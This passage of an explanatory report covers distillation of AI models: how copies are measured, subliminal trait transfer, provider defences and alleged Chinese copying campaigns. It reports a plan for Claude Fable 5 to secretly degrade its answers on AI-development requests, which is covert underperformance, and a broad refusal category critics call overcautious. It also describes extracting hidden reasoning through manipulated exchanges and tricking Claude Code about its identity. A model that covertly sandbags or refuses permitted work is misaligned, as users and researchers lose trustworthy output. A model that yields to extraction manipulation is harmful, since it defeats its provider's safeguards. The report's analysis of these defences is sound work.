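Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. The researchers added a false sentence to a passage about drought in the Amazon, crediting a prediction to "Stark Industries". ChatGPT and the copy both gave "Stark Industries" as the answer. Using the copy to select the most misleading sentences raised the attack's success by 26% on the copy and 11% on ChatGPT, so the copy shared some of ChatGPT's weaknesses but not all.

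*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a copy's fidelity to its target can also improve during training while its error on the task stays the same. This might happen if the copy learns the target's mistakes along with its correct answers.

Agreement is harder to interpret for agents, because every agent that completes a task has to take certain steps. To cancel a flight, an agent must call the cancellation tool, but it can choose whether to look up the reservation first. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool as mandatory if every successful model used it on that task, and measures agreement only on the other tools. The paper compares 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 customer-service tasks. Moonshot's Kimi-K2, in thinking mode, made the same optional choices as Sonnet 4.5 82.6% of the time, slightly more often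 than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 (81.0%).

That is weak evidence that Moonshot copied Claude. With thinking turned off, Kimi-K2 scored 70.2%, below GPT-4.1's 75.9%, and good agents may make the same choice because it is sensible. A controlled experiment better supports the method itself. Yang and colleagues trained a model on a known teacher's sessions. Their combined measure of tool habits showed the model becoming more similar to that teacher and less similar to an unrelated model, whereas ordinary similarity measures rose for both.

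### Can a judge tell the two models apart?

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, adapts a game from cryptography to measure fidelity:

1. A referee secretly picks either the target or the copy, with equal probability.
2. A judge sends up to q prompts and sees the chosen model's answers.
3. The judge guesses which model wrote them.

The judge's advantage is

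| P(correct guess) − 1/2 |,

which is 0 for random guessing and 0.5 for a perfect judge. A copy is (ε, q, t, A)-indistinguishable from its target if no judge in the class A, using at most q prompts and a computing budget of t, has an advantage greater than ε. The claim applies only to a stated distribution of prompts.

Hasan trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy a 3-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to copy a 3-billion-parameter one. Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, including coding, summarisation, formatting and conflicting instructions. Each smaller model was trained on the larger model's answers to 4,000 of these prompts and tested on the other 1,000. Training raised the average similarity in meaning between the two models' answers by 0.074 for Qwen, to 0.862, and by 0.060 for Llama, to 0.874.

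The first judges were small classifiers that learned to recognise which model had written an answer. Their accuracy fell after copying:

| Judge | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.8% | 59.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| RoBERTa | 58.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 49.9% |

The definition depends on the best judge. RoBERTa did no better than chance on the Llama copy, but DistilBERT still had an advantage of 0.045. On the Qwen copy, DistilBERT's advantage was 0.098.

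These judges saw only one answer at a time, and a small advantage grows as q increases. If a judge correctly identifies the source of 59.8% of single answers, whichever model wrote them, and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 101 answers would identify the model about 98% of the time. A low ε means little unless q is large enough to match how people will use the copy.

Hasan also had a Llama model judge which of two answers to the same prompt came from the target and which from the copy. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and only pairs where it chose the same answer both times counted. For Qwen, the judge's advantage over guessing fell from 0.158 before copying to 0.081 after. But after copying, the judge was consistent on only 53% of the pairs, and counting the rest as guesses reduces its advantage to about 0.04. The remaining differences were clearest in formatting,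 technical subjects, code, and prompts with typos or unusual wording.

None of these judges checked whether an answer was correct. A 3-billion-parameter judge could easily miss that the median function lacks `sorted`, much as the crowd workers missed false content in ChatGPT-style answers. A copy may therefore pass this test without having the target's skill, or fail it because of its formatting even though it does the task as well as the target.

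### Tests outside the prompt set

Hasan's test prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts, which makes the test relatively easy. Also testing a copy on harder tasks, longer tasks and other programming languages would better show whether it has learned a skill.

Harder tasks can expose a copy that learned only the target's answers. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) trained models on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Models trained only on solutions did well on familiar puzzles but much worse with larger grids or more boxes. Models trained with reasoning steps held up better. Hiding the target's reasoning may therefore protect a skill more than a copy's scores on familiar tasks suggest.

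A test can also be longer without being very different. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), small Qwen models learned from a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning about what a program would have done under different conditions. They did well on familiar types of program and reasonably well on longer ones, but the skill carried over only to a limited extent when the task had a new structure.

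Whether a copied coding skill carries over to other programming languages depends partly on the agent's tools. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained small models to find the relevant code in a project, then tested them on seven languages other than Python. Some learned from a DeepSeek model's Python sessions and others from the same number of sessions in several languages. Training on Python alone did far more harm to agents that searched with grep, which looks for exact text patterns, than to agents with a search tool that matches plain-English queries to code in any language. Among the models trained only on Python, those with the plain-English tool scored 28.82 points higher on average than those with grep. The small models seem to have learned what to look for, but those using grep also needed to know how it would be written in each language.

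A lower score in another language does not necessarily mean that the copying failed, so a fair test compares the copy with its target in each language separately. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), one version of an agent trained mainly on Python sessions repaired 55.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, but only 30.8% in SWE-bench Multilingual. The second benchmark has 300 tasks in languages such as Java, Go and Rust, according to *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026). An extra stage of training on a large set of sessions recorded without running any code improved the multilingual score considerably. But *SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports that leading models also tend to do better in Python and Java than in Go and C++.

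On long tasks, copies can improve on projects they have never seen. Kopiczko and colleagues removed all twelve SWE-bench projects from their training data, so their copies' gains at repairing bugs did not come from learning those projects' code. But they trained separate copies for bugs and for apps, and did not test whether one skill helped with the other. *ActionOPD* (2026) offers some evidence that agent skills can transfer. It trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models in two collections of practice environments, and their average scores on four other benchmarks rose by 3.3 to 6.9 points.

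Narrow training can also damage a student model's other abilities. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) used Qwen3-32B to teach Qwen3-8B from narrow datasets. The student came within 0.62 points of its teacher on the subjects it had trained on. On other subjects, it fell 2.96 points below its original score, although the teacher was generally better than the student on those subjects too. An attacker who wants only one skill may not mind this loss, but still has to define that skill correctly, because "repairing bugs" and "repairing bugs in Python" require different prompt sets.

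The result also depends on which version of a model is copied. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned from different versions of a science model. Learning from the version that had overfitted to one task gave Qwen3-8B its best score on that task but made it much worse at others. Learning from a more cautiously trained version still raised its score on the task by 13.38 points and preserved more of its other abilities.

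### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A copy can also acquire traits that never appear in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in experiments where the teacher and student shared a base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it by telling a Qwen model that it loved wolves and having it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then asked this student about its favourite animal. At the best LoRA settings, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) and to 97.9% with a ChatGPT version.

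The effect is fragile. Both results came from tests with the same system prompt as in training. When the researchers trained with the Qwen prompt and tested with the ChatGPT one, the share was at most 19.9%. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA and disappeared when they updated all of the model's weights. However, Cloud and colleagues found a strong and consistent effect with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there because the service's methods are secret.

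Someone copying a closed model usually has to start from another company's base model, which makes this kind of transfer unlikely. It is a greater concern for developers who distil their own models, since a filter that checks only the text's meaning would not catch it.

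## How providers make outputs harder to copy from

A provider has to give customers the answers they pay for, and those answers are enough to train many of the copies described so far. The provider can still withhold other information that comes with the answers, change how the target's words are selected, or watch for customers who seem to be collecting training data. All of these measures have some drawbacks for honest users.

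### Limiting token probabilities

Customers today usually get text without probabilities, partly because of an attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2024. A language model's last layer is a matrix that turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because this step is linear, the researchers could recover the matrix algebraically from scores that commercial APIs returned. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack.

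APIs that still return scores usually show only the K most likely tokens, with K often 5 or 20. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out how much this hides. If the API shows only relative scores, the target's full distribution remains uncertain by

U = (V − K)·e^τ / (Z + (V − K)·e^τ),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest score shown, and Z is the sum of e^score over the tokens shown. U is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of tokens, when both fit what the API returned.

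Suppose e^score is 60 for "average", 35 for "mean" and 5 for "sum", and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. Each of the 997 hidden tokens could have any value up to 5, so together they could add up to 4,985. U is then 4,985/5,085, or 0.98. If the API instead gave actual probabilities of 0.59, 0.34 and 0.05, the probabilities of the hidden tokens would have to add up to 0.02.

Without access to actual probabilities, the uncertainty U for a small Qwen model trained on maths averaged 0.908 with 20 tokens shown and was still 0.809 with 100. But many commercial APIs return these probabilities, and with them U averaged only 0.176 with 20 tokens.

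Nie and colleagues also tested how much skill a copy could gain from each kind of access. Their target was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fine-tuning had raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 4.0% to 44.6%. The copies started from the same model before fine-tuning. The last column below is calculated from the published shares.

| What the copy learned from | Share of the gain recovered | Approximate accuracy |
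|---|---|---|
| Top-K scores on the text of the problems | 12% | 9% |
| Scores for every token on the same text | 56% | 27% |
| Solutions written by the target | 96% | 43% |

The copies in the first two rows were trained only on how the target would continue each problem's text at each position, not on any of the target's solutions. The second copy closed 99% of the measured gap between its probabilities and the target's, but gained little more than half of the skill. Results were similar for code, where training on scores alone recovered 44–46% of the gain, while training on programs written by the target brought the copy up to the target's level.

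Copying was unusually easy here because both models started from the same weights. Even so, the results suggest that limiting access to probabilities does little to protect a skill, because most of it can be copied from the text alone. It does help protect the weights from attacks like the one by Carlini and colleagues. However, honest users lose a convenient way to check how sure a model is, and some use this to decide which answers a person should review.

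### Guarding the reasoning trace

Providers also withhold reasoning traces, since a copy can often learn more from a full trace than from a summary. This fails if someone can prompt the target into revealing the trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes people who obtained protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption or accessing stored conversations.

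In November 2026 OpenAI described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A Japanese news site gives the details in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026):

1. OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse attempts to draw out its reasoning, using attacks that worked in the past. The model should still answer ordinary requests for an explanation.
2. A classifier checks each incoming request for such attempts.
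3. Another classifier checks the output for leaked reasoning. It covers the values that the model sends to external tools as well as the answer.
4. The API ties saved reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If an earlier message changes, the API discards the reasoning that came after it.

OpenAI tested these defences with six attacking models, which adapted their approach to the target's responses and saw only what an outside customer would see. The table gives the attackers' average success rates.

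| What the attack tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, 10,000 attempts on earlier questions would have succeeded 5,400 times against the old system and 20 times against the new one. But both the model and the defences changed between the two columns, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI also designed the test, and people outside the company may attack in ways that its six models did not.

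The new rules affect developers who edit a conversation as it grows. For example, if an agent runs a test that prints a 5,000-line log, its developer might cut the log to ten lines before the next turn to save money. With GPT-6.2, that edit discards all the later reasoning. The model has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and tokens and may give a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without changing it, and offers its own tool that shortens conversations while keeping the later reasoning.

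Hiding the trace also makes agents harder for customers to supervise. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the trace's tokens and need to see them, because they often contain the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. The provider can still monitor traces, but customers have to rely on it to notice the problem.

### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published a month before OpenAI's results, cites early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters quotes the company describing the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. According to 日本時事新聞, the defences include a two-stage classifier and the figure covers Anthropic's own platform.

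Anthropic reported that it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It also acknowledged that some developers had to redesign their software and that it charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's document gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests, so it is hard to compare how much the two companies' defences affect legitimate users.

Wrongly blocking even 0.1% of legitimate requests could affect many people, since most requests are legitimate. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are attempts to extract reasoning. A classifier that catches all 1,000 but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop about 10,000 legitimate requests. About ten of every eleven blocked requests would then come from honest users, who would pay for them under Anthropic's policy.

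Both companies measured how much reasoning attackers obtained, but these figures don't show how good a copy someone could still build. Cutting the data by 90% does not necessarily cut the copy's skill by 90%. When Li and colleagues copied code synthesis in 2023, the first 5% of their prompts produced over a third of the total gain. Attackers also still get answers and summaries. In OpenAI's experiment, a copy trained on summaries scored 26.2% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 36.0% for one trained on full traces.

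Anthropic's figure is also limited because the company can only count the harvesting it recognises. OpenAI's test avoids this problem because the testers knew which requests were attacks, but its results are weaker evidence of what happens outside the laboratory.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can change its model's text, rather than withhold it, so that a copy trained on it learns less. Early versions of this idea protected classifiers. Diao and colleagues describe a 2020 defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi that gave wrong predictions for inputs unlike those the model normally handled. An honest customer with unusual data would therefore get wrong predictions too.

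Adding random mistakes to a language model's answers would be a poor way to protect it. Guha and colleagues found that copies trained on unfiltered answers did as well as copies trained on filtered ones, so occasional errors might annoy customers more than they weaken copies. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed a more selective method called antidistillation sampling. It steers the target model towards tokens that would increase a student model's loss on the tasks the student is meant to learn.

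A simple rule of this kind picks token v with a probability proportional to

p(v) · e^(λ·d(v)),

where p(v) is the target's normal probability, d(v) estimates how much training on v would harm a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider can't see the attacker's model, so it has to estimate d(v) using a model of its own.

Here is an invented example, again for the last word of "Returns the average":

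| Token | d(v) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | 0 | 60% | 51% | 39% |
| mean | 0.5 | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| sum | 2 | 5% | 11% | 24% |

Moving probability from "average" to "mean" doesn't harm the user, because both words are right. But the token that would most damage a student model's training is also the wrong answer, and at λ = 1 the user gets it about a quarter of the time. Raising λ therefore tends to lower the target's accuracy along with the copy's. The defence is only worth using if the copy's accuracy falls much faster, which requires enough tokens that damage training without harming the reader.

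Long reasoning traces probably contain more such tokens than short code does, since an intermediate step can be worded in many ways. In a one-line function, changing almost any token either makes no difference or breaks the program. Diao and colleagues object to the whole approach because any change to the target's distribution can make answers worse for honest users.

### Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling

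Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS) changes the random numbers used to select each token without changing the target model's probabilities. It is meant to counter an attacker who collects data through many accounts.

Normally, every request gets fresh random numbers. With LADS, they depend on what the request is about and how many times the account has already asked about it:

```python
group = group_by_meaning(prompt)
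visits[account, group] += 1
seed = secret_function(group, visits[account, group])
answer = target.generate(prompt, seed=seed)
```

The seed determines all the random choices in the answer. Two accounts asking about the same thing for the first time get the same seed, as do two accounts asking for the second time. In this invented example, both accounts ask twice for a function that reverses a string:

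| Request | Ordinary sampling | LADS |
|---|---|---|
| Account 1, first | slice | slice |
| Account 1, second | loop | loop |
| Account 2, first | `reversed` | slice |
| Account 2, second | recursion | loop |

Ordinary sampling gives the attacker four different solutions, but LADS gives only two. A customer with a single account notices no difference, because each answer still comes from the target's normal distribution and repeated requests still get independent answers. Diao and colleagues call the method lossless because it preserves both properties.

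The LADS paper proves the method's effect on copying for a simplified version without prompts. Suppose an attacker has K accounts and sends T requests from each. With ordinary sampling, the gap between a copy's loss on its training data and its loss on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With LADS, all accounts receive the same T answers, so the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. For 50 accounts, the gap is about seven times as large (√50 ≈ 7.07). With real prompts, the effect also depends on the size of the task's range of possible queries.

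The researchers tested LADS on image generation, maths and code. For maths and code, the target was a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model and the copies had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The copies became less accurate, as the theory predicts. The method should best protect skills that keep improving with more data, and do much less for skills a copy can learn from a few hundred answers.

LADS is "lossless" only for each account considered separately. If thirty students in a class each ask for a short program to discuss, LADS could give all of them the same one, whereas ordinary sampling would give them some variety. A company whose employees have individual accounts could notice the same thing. This loss of variety seems a small drawback compared with wrong answers.

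### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to its text and can later detect with a secret key. In one common design, the key determines how the vocabulary is split in half at each position, and the target is made slightly more likely to pick tokens from one half. Readers don't notice, because the choice is mostly between words that would both fit. A scheme called GINSEW instead adds a secret wave-shaped signal to the sampling process.

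A copy fine-tuned on watermarked text can retain traces of the watermark, which is why Sander and colleagues called watermarks "radioactive" in 2024 work cited by Diao and colleagues. A statistical test can detect these traces even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked.

The test counts how often a model chooses tokens from the favoured half. An unrelated model should do so about 50% of the time. If a suspected copy does so 51% of the time, it will choose 510 favoured tokens in 1,000 instead of 500, which is well within the normal variation of about 16. In 100,000 tokens, it will choose 51,000 instead of 50,000, and that difference of 1,000 is more than six times the normal variation of 158. If the tokens are independent, chance would produce such a result less than once in a billion tests.

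This is much better evidence than similar tool use, because an unrelated model has no reason to prefer tokens that a secret key selected.

A watermark doesn't make text any less useful for training. The provider can test a copy for the watermark only once the copy is available to query, and by then it already has the skill. A positive test gives the provider evidence for a lawsuit, a sanctions case or a public accusation, and watermarking may also deter some copying. The test shows that a model learned from marked text, but not how its developer got that text, which might have come from conversations that users posted online.

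Most watermarks slightly alter the target model's output distribution. This is a bigger problem for code than for prose, since a line such as `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` leaves little choice of tokens. A weak watermark is therefore hard to detect in code, and strengthening it could introduce bugs.

### Watching how customers use the API

A provider can also look for copying while it happens. Academic work on this began by monitoring single accounts. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, flags an account when the distribution of its successive queries looks abnormal. QUEEN, from 2025, measures how sensitive the queries are and distorts the output once that sensitivity passes a threshold.

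Providers now also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains why, using the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. Many customers might send a similar prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set.

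Anthropic uses classifiers to recognise patterns of copying in its traffic, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning for use as training data. It uses other tools to look for coordinated activity across accounts, and shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

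OpenAI links accounts by the features of their requests and registrations, then acts against the whole group. 日本時事新聞 reports that this affects between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026. Since 20 November, companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models have also needed its approval, though companies that only build the models into their own apps have not.

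The number of closed accounts measures a provider's effort more than its success. It doesn't show how much data those accounts had already collected, how many of them belonged to honest customers, or how many other copying accounts went unnoticed.

Providers are likely to make mistakes because ordinary business use can look much like copying. Li and colleagues sent 8,000 summarisation prompts that all began with the same sentence, and a company documenting its own software might send the same kind of prompts. Links between accounts help providers tell the two apart, but a large company may also have many accounts doing similar work. Stricter identity checks mostly burden students, researchers and small firms, who are also the least able to wait for approval.

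### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A provider that flags a request can refuse it, switch to a weaker model or quietly give a worse answer. Anthropic planned to do the last of these with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

The model's system card, which describes its testing and safeguards, said that Claude would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and limit its own effectiveness without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* infers that Anthropic was worried that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile".

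Keeping changes to a model's answers secret helps defend against copying. Someone who knows that an answer is bad can leave it out of a training set, but may include it if the change is hidden. However, honest researchers can't recognise the bad answers either. If Fable 5 wrote a faulty training script, a researcher testing its abilities would not know whether the model or the safeguard had caused the fault. Critics feared that this would make benchmark results unreliable and hinder research in the public interest. Some also argued that it would make all of Anthropic's models difficult to trust.

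Anthropic soon reversed its decision after accusations of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It would now visibly redirect flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests that triggered its cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

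Accounts differ on what the safeguard was for. WinBuzzer (2026) describes it as a response to suspected distillation, but Anthropic's statement refers to "frontier LLM development", a much broader category that could include someone who asks for help with a new training method and has no interest in copying Claude.

The visible version still restricts those users, but they can now see when it happens and ask elsewhere. Willison (2026) welcomed the end of secrecy but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

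## What copying means for restricting access through an API

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, but if it keeps the weights and sells access through an API, it can decide, request by request, what the model does and for whom. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this second arrangement "structured access" in 2022. It aims to let people use a model's safe abilities while keeping its dangerous ones out of general reach. This works only if users can't get round the restrictions, and copying a skill through prompts is one way to do that.

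Under structured access, the provider keeps the weights, can refuse requests and can withdraw the service. Keeping the weights secret still protects most of the model, because outsiders can't fine-tune the original or remove its refusals, and copying gives them only the skills that their prompts covered, usually at a lower level.

When a model refuses a request, the attacker gets neither an answer nor a training example. If a model won't write programs that exploit software flaws, nobody can train a copy on its exploits. But the same model may answer thousands of ordinary requests to find and fix bugs. A copy trained on those answers could learn much of what writing an exploit requires, and its owner would decide which requests it refuses.

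Cutting off a copier's API access stops it from collecting new answers, but doesn't affect the answers it has already saved or a copy it has already trained. The cutoff matters more over time, because a copy doesn't improve when the original model does, so the copier needs continued access to keep up. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during one copying campaign, the company doing the copying redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

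### The campaigns on record

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to improve their own models.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
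| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agents' coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check it.

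Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a mature trade in which the top reseller of Claude access has completed over 50,000 transactions and a service called CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. Closing accounts makes copying more expensive, but sellers already include that cost in their prices.

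Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of a campaign that used 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks. This averages about 27 interactions per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send, so a provider that examined accounts one at a time could easily miss the campaign.

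Johnson's article is mainly about a newer accusation. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, which left Moonshot less than two months to collect its answers and train on them. That is long enough to fine-tune a model, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and most of its training had probably finished before Fable was released.

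On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It traced the earliest activity to the first week of July. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but without hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

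Other details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 was on sale until after mid-2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates would be wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to get its answers. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists to establish what went into any particular model.

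The public record consists mostly of the accusers' claims. Moonshot did not answer a request for comment before Johnson's July article appeared. Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article on the February accusations, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, includes no reply from any of the three companies.

### How much did the copiers gain?

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks Anthropic has good reason to be concerned but doubts that distillation is a "crucial factor" in what these companies achieve after a model's initial training.

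Lambert estimated how much text Anthropic's February figures represent, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Here is the calculation for each company:

| Company | At 10,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 130 billion | 325 billion |

The estimates for Moonshot and MiniMax add up to between 164 and 410 billion tokens, which Lambert gives as 150 to 400 billion. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. On these assumptions, MiniMax alone collected between 6 and 16 times as much text as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained, enough to make a real difference to a model.

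CNAS compares the same estimate with the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that the extracted text would be orders of magnitude larger even if divided among the three companies. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens. That is 8 to 21 times as much as R1 used, or closer to one order of magnitude. The split was also far from equal, and DeepSeek's share of the text from Claude comes to less than 4 billion tokens, which is smaller than R1's fine-tuning data.

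All these figures depend on what Anthropic counts as an exchange. If it means one request, the estimate may be much too high for agents, because an agent resends the earlier part of its session at every turn. Suppose a session has 40 requests and each adds 500 tokens. The first request handles 500 tokens and the last handles 20,000, so the average is 10,250, just inside Lambert's range. But the session contains only 20,000 distinct tokens, or 500 per request. At that rate, the 16.4 million exchanges from Moonshot and MiniMax would yield 8.2 billion tokens of distinct text, less than half of what Olmo 3 used. If an exchange means a whole session, Lambert's range is reasonable, since the agent sessions that Raoof and colleagues collected averaged nearly 15,000 tokens.

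CNAS also argues that copying brings a large benefit. The accused companies are technically skilled and compete in a cutthroat market, so spending so much effort on copying would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. This is a good argument that copying helps but a weak one that it is essential, because even a small improvement could justify the cost. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, 150 billion tokens would cost $1.2 million if all were input, and 400 billion would cost $16 million if all were output. Resellers and shared subscriptions may well have been cheaper. CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

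CNAS also cites Chinese researchers such as Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who urged the country's AI companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get such data elsewhere. Both points are consistent with heavy copying, but neither measures what the copying adds.

Measuring the effect of copying directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the runs would be extremely expensive. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Copying could explain this if coding is easier to copy, but so could a decision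 to spend limited resources on skills that customers will pay for.

Lambert's doubts rest partly on two limits described earlier. Answers from a stronger model sometimes make the student worse, and the student has to generate its own attempts for reinforcement learning. Lambert sees API access mainly as a substitute for scarce processors, since a company can buy answers as it needs them instead of building a data centre. On this view, copying saves the accused companies time and computing, most of all for skills they don't yet know how to train into their own models.

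Lambert's narrower claim fits the published evidence better. The experiments on copying show substantial gains in chosen skills, but none shows that a company could build a leading general model mainly from the answers of another company's model. However, Lambert wrote in February, before the accusations about Fable and the agencies' advisory, and the agencies may also have secret evidence.

### Do copies lose the safeguards?

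Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities can spread without them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes the same argument about coding, saying that copies keep strong abilities but learn "little, if any" of the source's safety training. Neither document includes measurements.

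The argument makes sense for a copy of one skill. A model learns to refuse from examples, as it learns any other answer. Someone who sends 10,000 Java functions for translation gets no refusals, so the copy learns nothing about when to refuse. An attacker who receives refusals will probably discard them as useless. The copy refuses whatever its starting model refused, unless fine-tuning has weakened those refusals or its developer adds safety training.

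Copying doesn't always remove safeguards, though, and safe behaviour can pass to a copy along with style. When Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA on ChatGPT's conversations in 2023, the copies wrote less toxic text as the training data grew, because they learned to refuse requests as ChatGPT did. But these were broad copies trained on everyday chat, which includes refusals, and the test measured offensive language rather than help with a cyberattack.

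A proper test would send the same harmful requests to the target, to the copy, and to the small model before training. Suppose the target refuses 95% of them and the copy refuses 60%. If the small model also refused 60% before training, copying passed on no safeguards but did not remove any. If it refused 80%, training weakened its safeguards. Comparing the copy only with the target wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

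Even if a copy inherits every refusal, those refusals give limited protection once other people have its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says anyone can remove the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, because Zhipu published the weights. The figure applies to any model with public weights, whether or not its developer copied another, but copying may give the model a dangerous skill that it would otherwise lack.

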